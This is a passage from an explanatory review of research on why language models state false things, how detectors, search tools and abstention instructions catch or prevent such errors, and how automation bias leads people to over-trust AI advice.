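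The wording of a question can also cause a model to give a false answer. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* separates errors caused by the prompt from errors that arise within the model. The distinction is useful, though many errors require both a misleading prompt and a model that follows it.

A model can state something false because the question assumes something false. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created 62,411 plausible names for things that do not exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Battle for Wagner". They recombined parts of real names and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply other than an abstention counted as a hallucination. Six small open models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what such a name meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed.

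The gap is wider in some stronger models. For invented technical terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on 41.6% of questions about what a term meant, but only 6.3% of questions about whether it existed. So the model could often reject a term when asked directly, but explained it anyway when the question assumed it was real. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B explained 50.9% of the invented terms, compared with 26.4% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

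Some of the low scores reflect general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false information in 11 of them. One, from Qwen 3 8B, correctly expressed doubt that the "Delta Air train crash" was a known event, but then described a different incident that was also false. Jung and Gonen tested the models without web search, which they noticed often helps commercial chatbots abstain on such questions.

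A question can also leave out something the answer depends on. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once without its main subject. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Nobody can know the answer to the short version, so the best reply is usually to ask which chief the user means.

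The models asked for clarification or declined on only 33.7% of the incomplete questions. Among the answers they attempted, the error rate rose from 39.1% for complete questions to 52.0% for incomplete ones. Part of the increase could come from which questions they skipped, since they did not attempt the same ones in both conditions. But Sadi and colleagues also compared the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions. The model was right only on the complete version in 97 cases and only on the incomplete version in 20, so the missing detail clearly did harm.

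As a share of all questions, though, wrong answers fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models answered fewer questions. Right answers fell much more, from 59.9% to 31.8%. Someone who asks an incomplete question is therefore about as likely as before to get a wrong answer but much less likely to get a right one, so they have less reason to trust any answer they get.

The wording of an answer gave little warning that it was wrong. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were still wrong, compared with 64.0% of hedged ones. The models did little or no reasoning before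 answering, so these figures may overstate the problem for models that reason at length.

A user rarely sees why a particular answer is false, but each cause tends to leave a sign that a tester can look for. The signs are clues and not proof, because several causes can produce the same error:

| Cause | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| The fact was rare or absent in training | Details change from run to run, while answers about well-known cases are right |
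| Training or scoring rewarded guessing | The model abstains more when the prompt states a penalty for errors |
| The model recognizes a name but lacks the fact | It answers about a famous name but abstains on the same question about an obscure one |
| The training data contained the error | The same false answer recurs and matches a claim that people have published |
| The model ignored or misread a source | The answer conflicts with a passage in the prompt |
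| The question assumed something false | The model rejects the assumption when asked about it directly |
| The question left out a necessary detail | The answer changes when the user adds the detail |
| The model handles the task poorly | The error disappears when the model works step by step |

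## Which safeguards catch or prevent false output?

No single safeguard deals with every kind of false output, because each relies on different evidence. Repeated sampling exposes answers that vary from run to run, a probe finds signs of error in the model's activations, and a source check compares a claim with a document. Developers can also prevent some errors by connecting the model to a search tool or by getting it to abstain more often, though it will then decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

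### Asking the same question several times

To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues first ask a model the same question ten times, with sampling random enough for the answers to differ. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group only if each entails the other. In reply to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. In reply to a question about where someone was born, "Vienna" and "Austria" do not, because a birth in Vienna entails a birth in Austria but not the reverse. The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups,

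H = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the answers in group *i*. This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version also uses the probabilities that the model gave them, and performs about as well.

Suppose the question is the year of an obscure court decision, and six of ten answers give 2009, three give 2011 and one gives 2013. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers are 2009, the entropy is 0, the minimum. If the decision actually dates from 2010, those ten answers are all wrong, but no threshold would flag them because the entropy is still 0.

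The method can therefore catch a persistent error only if the wrong answers differ from one another. It also raises false alarms. If 2009 is the right year in the first case, the score is still 0.90, so a system that warns users at that level will flag a correct answer on most runs.

Grouping answers by meaning causes some false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and treated a correct answer as uncertain.

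In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models that are now old. They reported AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain entropy, which treats rewordings of the same answer as different answers. These figures cover all wrong answers, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect, so the method would probably score higher on arbitrary errors alone.

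A long answer has to be split into separate claims before it can be checked for consistency, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which parts of her life they cover. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they checked whether the new answers agreed with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

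### Cheaper detectors and trained ones

Generating five to ten extra answers multiplies the computation for each question by five to ten. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided most of this computation with a **probe**, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They trained it to predict from a single run whether semantic entropy would be high. It worked even with activations from before the first token of the answer, though it was less accurate than sampling. Training the probe requires only questions and the model's repeated replies, not labelled answers. Because the probe learns to predict semantic entropy, it should also miss errors that the model always repeats.

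Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, do without both repeated sampling and activations. Their method uses the model's probabilities for the next token. When one token is almost certain, the entropy at that step is near zero, and it rises when many tokens are plausible. The score for an answer is

√(F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy)),

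where F(*h*) is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers with an entropy of *h* or less. If an answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 60% of the reference tokens and its highest is above 98% of them, the score is √(0.60 × 0.98), or about 0.77. Including the highest value means that one very uncertain token, such as the year in a fluent sentence, can raise the score of the whole answer.

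Across 80 pairings of models and question sets, this score beat semantic entropy about 72% of the time, but the two did not differ significantly when Villani and colleagues ranked all the methods. They built the reference set from the same answers they used to test the score, which may have inflated its results. They also acknowledge that the score is weak on answers of fewer than ten tokens and cannot detect a falsehood that the model learned as fact. The tokens of such a falsehood look just as certain as those of a true answer.

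Semantic entropy has done much worse in more recent tests than in the 2024 ones. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on identical answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models for three detectors. SAPLMA is a probe trained on answers that a grader has labelled right or wrong.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Plain entropy | SAPLMA |
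|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.51–0.62 | 0.65–0.83 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.51–0.61 | 0.54–0.74 | 0.70–0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.52–0.56 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.57–0.67 |

In tests by Li and colleagues, plain entropy did better than semantic entropy on question answering with all four models, although semantic entropy had done clearly better in 2024. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues drew five extra answers per question instead of ten. They also included multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage. Correct answers to these vary little in wording, so grouping them by meaning adds little. Semantic entropy still does well on short trivia questions, scoring 0.91 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.81 on Llama 3.3 70B in 2025 tests.

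SAPLMA's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because Li and colleagues trained and tested it on different questions from the same datasets. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar probe performed worse when the test questions came from a dataset not used in its training. A company whose customers ask about any topic should expect lower scores than those in the table.

None of the 16 detectors reached 0.70 on summaries with any of the models, so faithfulness errors seem hard to find without comparing the summary with its source. Asking the model to state its confidence, which any user can do, scored 0.62 to 0.68 on question answering and close to chance on summaries.

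### Probes that flag invented names

Most of these detectors give one score to a whole answer, which helps little when a three-page memo contains one invented case. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model generates them. For training data, they had open models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date or citation and label it as supported or not.

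At each token, the probe takes the model's activations **h** from a layer near the end of the network and computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The score for a name is the highest *p* of any of its tokens. The probe adds almost no computation to generating the answer. If the lawyer's assistant had run the probe, it could have flagged *Harrow v. Pine Freight* before the sentence was complete.

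On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version of semantic entropy for long text scored 0.71. Obeso and colleagues raised the probe's score to 0.90 by adding small trainable components to the model, which can slightly change what the model writes. The gap between this stronger probe and semantic entropy was wider on medical questions, a type of prompt absent from the training data, where they scored 0.91 and 0.60.

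The stronger probe catches about 70% of the invented names at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. How useful that is depends on how often the model invents names. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 names, 200 of them invented. The probe flags 140 invented names and 80 real ones, so about 64% of its warnings are right. If a better model invents only 20 of the 1,000, the same probe flags 14 invented names and 98 real ones, so only one warning in eight is right. Users who meet that many false alarms may well ignore the warnings.

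Errors in the labels also limit how good the probe can be. A human checker agreed with Claude's label for 84% of 50 sampled names, and in a separate test the labelling missed about a fifth of the errors that Obeso and colleagues planted.

The probe is poorly suited to catching false statements about real things. For example, a memo that attributes a real opinion to the wrong real judge contains no invented name to flag. Obeso and colleagues also did not train the probe to find conflicts with a source document. It did fairly well at spotting wrong answers to mathematics problems, which suggests that it detects some more general sign of error, but relying on that for an untested task would be risky.

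A probe needs access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, but they could run the finished text through an open model fitted with a probe. In most cases, AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe on one model was used on another model's text. Probes on smaller models performed worse on text from larger ones, perhaps because a small model lacks some of the facts stored in a large one.

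### Search tools and source checks

Connecting a model to a search tool greatly reduces factual errors on short questions with one clear answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, compared with about 22% for the smaller GPT-5-mini when it guessed without search. An estimated 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

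Long answers with citations are much harder. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model continued each conversation with two follow-up questions. They instructed the model under test to cite a source for every factual claim. For every subject except programming, an automated judge then split the answers into single claims and checked whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

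A cited paper can exist without supporting the claim attached to it, and looking up the title won't catch this error. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says that the reference answers should not change over time.

The results for questions about research papers show how differently search affects the two kinds of failure:

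| Model | Cited source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers, but many faithfulness errors remained. With search, 29.6% of Opus 4.5's claims and 52.6% of GPT-5.2's failed at least one check. A tool that only confirms a source exists, like the Free Law Project's citation lookup, could have caught at most about a quarter of Opus 4.5's failures and an eighth of GPT-5.2's.

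An unsupported claim can still be true, since the model may have learned it in training and cited the wrong source. The figures also come from questions that Fan and colleagues made difficult on purpose, and both models now have successors. Part of the problem was that the models could not open PDF files, the format of many research papers. The gap between the two models may be partly due to their choice of sources, because Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, whose details it could not always read.

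Search didn't always reduce failures. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate of failed claims was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, while Opus 4.5's fell from 44.8% to 33.0%. On programming questions, where the judge looked for made-up packages and functions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's responses with failures from 32.2% to 15.8%, but Opus 4.5's rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. A buyer can't assume that a search tool that works well in one field will work well in another.

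Checking whether a source supports a claim is also slower and less reliable than checking whether the source exists. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, and they agreed on support for 92.5% of the claims. The automated judge, which fetches the full text of sources, matched the students' consensus on 97.0% of decisions about existence but only 87.9% of those about support. SAFE, an older checker, matched it on 81.8% of decisions about support. SAFE uses only search-result snippets, which may leave out the table or footnote needed to check a claim.

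Mistakes can also carry over within a conversation. Depending on the model and the subject, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. The model receives the whole conversation as input each time, including its own errors. Someone who finds an invented citation may therefore do better to start a new conversation.

None of these checks shows whether the assistant really ran the search it describes, which takes a log of its actions.

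### Getting the model to abstain

The simplest safeguard is an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested one on 50 items, only ten of which included enough information to answer. Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini answered when it should have abstained on 38% of the 50 items. With it, the rate fell to 0%, but the model also refused one of the ten answerable items. Because so few items were answerable, the true rate of such refusals could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

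Not every model reliably follows an instruction to abstain. Hintsanen tested another 100 questions that came with no source, and counted any answer as a failure. All three models were told to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did so every time, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 of the questions.

Hintsanen also tested a separate program that blocks an answer if its support looks too weak. The program computes

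*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

and blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. *A* is the level of agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* is the similarity of the answers when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that also appear in the supplied text. This program refused none of the answerable items, but it let through 70% of GPT-4o-mini's answers when two supplied sources contradicted each other.

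This follows from the formula, because in these cases the model chose one source and kept to it, so its answers agreed with each other and shared words with the text. Even with the lowest values that Hintsanen reports for such answers (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26), *S* is about 0.54, just under the limit. Matching words can show that an answer resembles something in a source, but not that another source contradicts it. With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction caught all ten of these conflicts.

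In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer SimpleQA questions while a probe scored each token, and they replaced the answer with an abstention as soon as any score passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, which is at most 24 right answers and at least 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing the false ones meaningfully also removed about half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this trade-off impractical for products that people expect to be helpful.

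How many right answers a system loses by abstaining depends on how well it can separate them from wrong ones. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, which lost only about a seventh of its right answers. A system that abstains can also go on to search for more evidence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a high uncertainty score to trigger this search, so that the system searches only when it probably needs to.

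In a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented works of art and papers, and about real but little-known ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave false answers more often on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, enough for the model to guess from but too little for it to be right. Questions about obscure real items are good ones to send to a search tool, since the facts exist and somebody has probably published them.

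### Results for each type of error

A detector's overall score doesn't show which errors it finds, so Kim and colleagues tested 14 detection methods from 2021 to 2025 separately on each category of their taxonomy. They gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, short factual questions from SimpleQA and a trivia set, without supplying any documents. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model gets the question right under some other wording or setting, and a confabulation if the error persists.

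As an earlier section explained, allowing "I don't know" in one of the test instructions cut persistent errors from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, mostly by reclassifying them as expressed uncertainty. The answer to the original question may be as wrong as before, and stated as confidently.

Seven of the 14 methods rely on estimates of uncertainty. Their average results were:

| | Persistent errors | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
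|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Errors missed, with "I don't know" permitted in labelling | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, with "I don't know" permitted in labelling | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The correction rates cover only the errors that a method had already detected. Out of 100 semantic illusions, these methods would detect about 64 and correct about 19. Out of 100 persistent errors, they would detect about 66 and correct two or three. Finding an error is therefore much easier than fixing it, at least without new information. The detectors also missed half of the persistent errors that remained when "I don't know" was a permitted answer.

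The detection methods gave their highest average risk scores to expressed uncertainty, the category in which the model shows that it is unsure under at least one condition. A detector can score well overall largely by flagging questions on which a simple instruction would have produced a warning anyway. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the three categories separately.

The best signal depended on the type of error. Methods that use the model's own statements of confidence were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting persistent errors, which come with no such statement. Methods that compare several answers corrected the most semantic illusions, which makes sense because a right answer sometimes appears among the samples. Of the uncertainty signals, activations detected persistent errors best. This fits the results for probes, which can flag an answer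 even when it doesn't vary.

Only methods that add outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20% of those they detected, though they corrected semantic illusions more often. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often lacked the fact the model was missing. If so, checking the search results before the model uses them should improve these methods.

Individual methods vary widely around these averages. For example, the share of persistent errors missed has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across the seven. The outside-knowledge group contains only three methods, and the study did not cover large models, long answers or questions about a supplied document. The 20% figure is a poor guide to what search can do for a leading model, since GPT-5 with web search answers about 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

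## What is automation bias, and how strongly does generative AI produce it?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much and check it too little. Researchers first studied it in aviation, and some experiments with generative AI have produced it very strongly. In one series of experiments, people almost stopped answering "I don't know" once they could ask an AI. But experimenters usually get such results by giving people far more wrong advice than a current model would, so the results are a poor guide to how often automation bias causes harm in ordinary work.

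### Origins in aviation

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, when computers already did much of the work of navigating airliners and watching for faults. They meant using automation as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information and weighing it. A year later, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the *misuse* of automation, relying on it too much, from its *disuse*, neglecting it when it would help. False alarms often lead to disuse.

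*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computerized aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for dangerous readings. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

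The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

These are high error rates, but the aid still improved the students' total scores:

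| Type of event | Number of events | Average correct, with aid | Average correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as a success, because it showed that the student had noticed the event. Students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses than those without it where the aid failed, and about eleven more elsewhere. According to the published article's abstract, the students without an aid outperformed the others, but this is true only for the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the result should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. The result might equally have supported installing the aid and improving how people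 used it.

A commission error can happen in two ways. Someone may follow an instruction without looking at any other evidence, or may discount evidence against it. Steven Schwartz made the second kind of mistake when he cited *Varghese* after failing to find it.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there when they described their decisions afterwards. People's accounts of what they checked are therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

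### Complacency, overreliance and algorithm aversion

**Complacency** is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency and automation bias overlap, since both can produce omission errors. But someone who thinks about a wrong recommendation and then follows it shows automation bias without complacency.

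In the classic 1993 experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people control a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people detected failures well in both conditions. Constant good performance can therefore make people monitor a system less closely, but mainly when they have something else to do.

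This is awkward for AI developers, because they are trying to build a steadily reliable assistant. But weaker monitoring doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 documents and a reviewer catches 60, so 40 get through. If a better model makes only 20 errors in the same documents, at most 20 get through, even if the reviewer stops checking. The danger is greater if the remaining errors are more serious, or if an employer cites the reviewer's presence as a reason to use the model for riskier work.

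**Overreliance** is a broader term than automation bias. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it, for counting incidents, as relying on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. This definition applies whatever the cause, which may be automation bias, deadlines or bad management. For example, if a law firm gives its staff no time to look up citations, they may overrely on an assistant they distrust.

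**Algorithm aversion** is the opposite tendency. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided betting on it, even when it outperformed the human alternative. Other researchers have found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from a machine. A person may show both, depending on the task and what they have seen the machine do.

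Doctors have followed bad AI advice, but they have also failed to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, now an old model. Access did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources. Counting only the bad advice those physicians accepted would have missed most of what went wrong.

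### How to measure it

A fair measurement therefore counts two kinds of error:

wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice

correct advice rejected / all correct advice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, call the first rate undercorrection and the second overcorrection. Someone who rejects everything has the lowest possible undercorrection rate and the highest possible overcorrection rate. A good reviewer keeps both low, which requires telling good advice from bad, not just being suspicious.

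The first rate doesn't measure bias by itself, because it includes mistakes people would have made without advice. If 30% of people get a question wrong by themselves and 50% get it wrong after wrong advice, the advice raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. Measuring that increase requires a comparison group that receives no advice.

Many studies compare wrong advice with correct advice instead of with no advice. Suppose doctors score 70% alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Of the 25-point gap between correct and wrong advice, 10 points are harm from the wrong advice and 15 are the benefit of the correct advice.

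Another method is to record people's answers before and after they see the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, did this with 560 AI-supported estimates of whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. It reports that participants abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. It puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 out of 560).

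That rate covers all 560 assessments, so it understates how easily wrong advice swayed the experts. In many assessments the failure could not happen, because the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was already wrong. If only 140 combined a correct first estimate with wrong advice, the experts would have abandoned a correct estimate in 27% of those cases. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but when experts did follow wrong advice under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

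### When trust is reasonable

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued in 2003 that researchers had been too quick to accuse operators of complacency. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even an operator who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures, and a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look and then show that the real one looked less often.

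The same idea gives a simple rule for checking an AI's output. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss the check would then prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a lawyer can check a citation in five minutes and would catch 95% of invented ones, each of which would otherwise take 100 hours to deal with. Checking is worth doing if more than about one citation in 1,140 is invented. For a diner who repeats a fact from the assistant and risks at most ten minutes' embarrassment, the same check is worth doing only if the chance of error is above 53%. The two may trust the assistant equally, but if neither checks, only the lawyer shows automation bias, because only the lawyer has skipped a check worth doing.

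Skitka's experiment meets this test only in part. She did not specify how much each error mattered, so nobody can calculate an ideal rate of checking, and trusting the aid did raise the total score. But two results are hard to explain as sensible trust. The students thought the aid was only about 82% reliable, when it was really 94%, so their own estimate gave them more reason to check it than the true figure did. Students who had the aid also did no better at following the target with the joystick, so they do not seem to have saved attention for that task. They would probably have gained several more points by using the aid as a prompt and the gauges to decide what to do.

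### Advice that was almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions wrong. After the first experiment, they replaced the live model with wrong answers it had already given.

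In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
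| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The effect was large in every experiment and about the same whether or not people asked for the advice. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks.

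In the second experiment, the only one to measure confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100, while accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. Confidence was therefore close to accuracy without AI, but about 66 points above it with AI. The scale did not ask for a probability, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that people using AI were overconfident.

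In the third experiment, people were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. However, they had only 10 cents to lose from a wrong answer, and a doctor or lawyer has much more.

The payments also make it possible to apply Moray's kind of standard. Because gains and losses are equal, the break-even point for answering is again a 50% chance of being right. In the second experiment, people with AI lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, and people without it lost about 8 cents, so both groups would have done better to decline every question. But people with AI mistakenly believed its advice and reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed.

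Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what someone could have known beforehand, and participants got no feedback showing that this tool was bad. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so a participant used to such models had some reason to expect good answers. The jump in confidence still looks excessive for details this obscure, and a quick web search might have settled some of them.

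A study in which the AI's advice is always wrong also cannot show whether people can tell good advice from bad. It gives them no good advice to accept, so someone who stubbornly ignored the AI would look like an ideal user. The design doesn't show whether people decline less often when the advice is usually correct, which Marcoccia and colleagues note is untested. If they do, they might simply get more answers right.

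Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often an AI adviser was right. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the adviser, which argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had not learned to tell the two apart. Trust started high, rather than building slowly, and fell only when people saw evidence that the adviser was wrong.

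In another of these experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. Talking with an AI also persuaded people more than being told only which answer it favoured. This suggests that an AI's ability to argue adds to any trust people place in a machine. However, the questions were hard. Students answering without help chose the right one of two answers only 47% of the time, so many participants had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

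### Reviewing an AI's work

At work, people often review a mix of right and wrong output, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Their 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. Each figure was labelled correct "according to the AI", although the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. The researchers scored the last seven of ten tables, four of which had wrong figures.

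The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting them takes extra effort or when they view AI more favourably. Both findings are accurate, but the extra effort did not make people less accurate overall. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were 68% accurate overall, compared with 66% for participants who only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

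People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage arose partly because four in seven of the supposed AI's suggestions were wrong, and it could reverse with a more accurate system. For example, a hypothetical sceptic might miss 30% of errors and reject 25% of correct figures, while a more trusting reviewer misses 45% and rejects 15%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic makes mistakes on about 28% of the figures and the trusting reviewer on about 32%. If only one figure in twenty is wrong, the sceptic's rate is about 25% and the trusting reviewer's about 17%.

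Some of the mistakes had little to do with trust in the AI. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions count, probably because they did not understand the rule. In another table that required specialist knowledge, only 21% of participants accepted the suggested figure, even though it was right. If they had been deferring to the AI, more of them would have accepted it. Every participant saw suggestions attributed to an AI, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without the suggestions.

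Two experiments with doctors found larger effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians.

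Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

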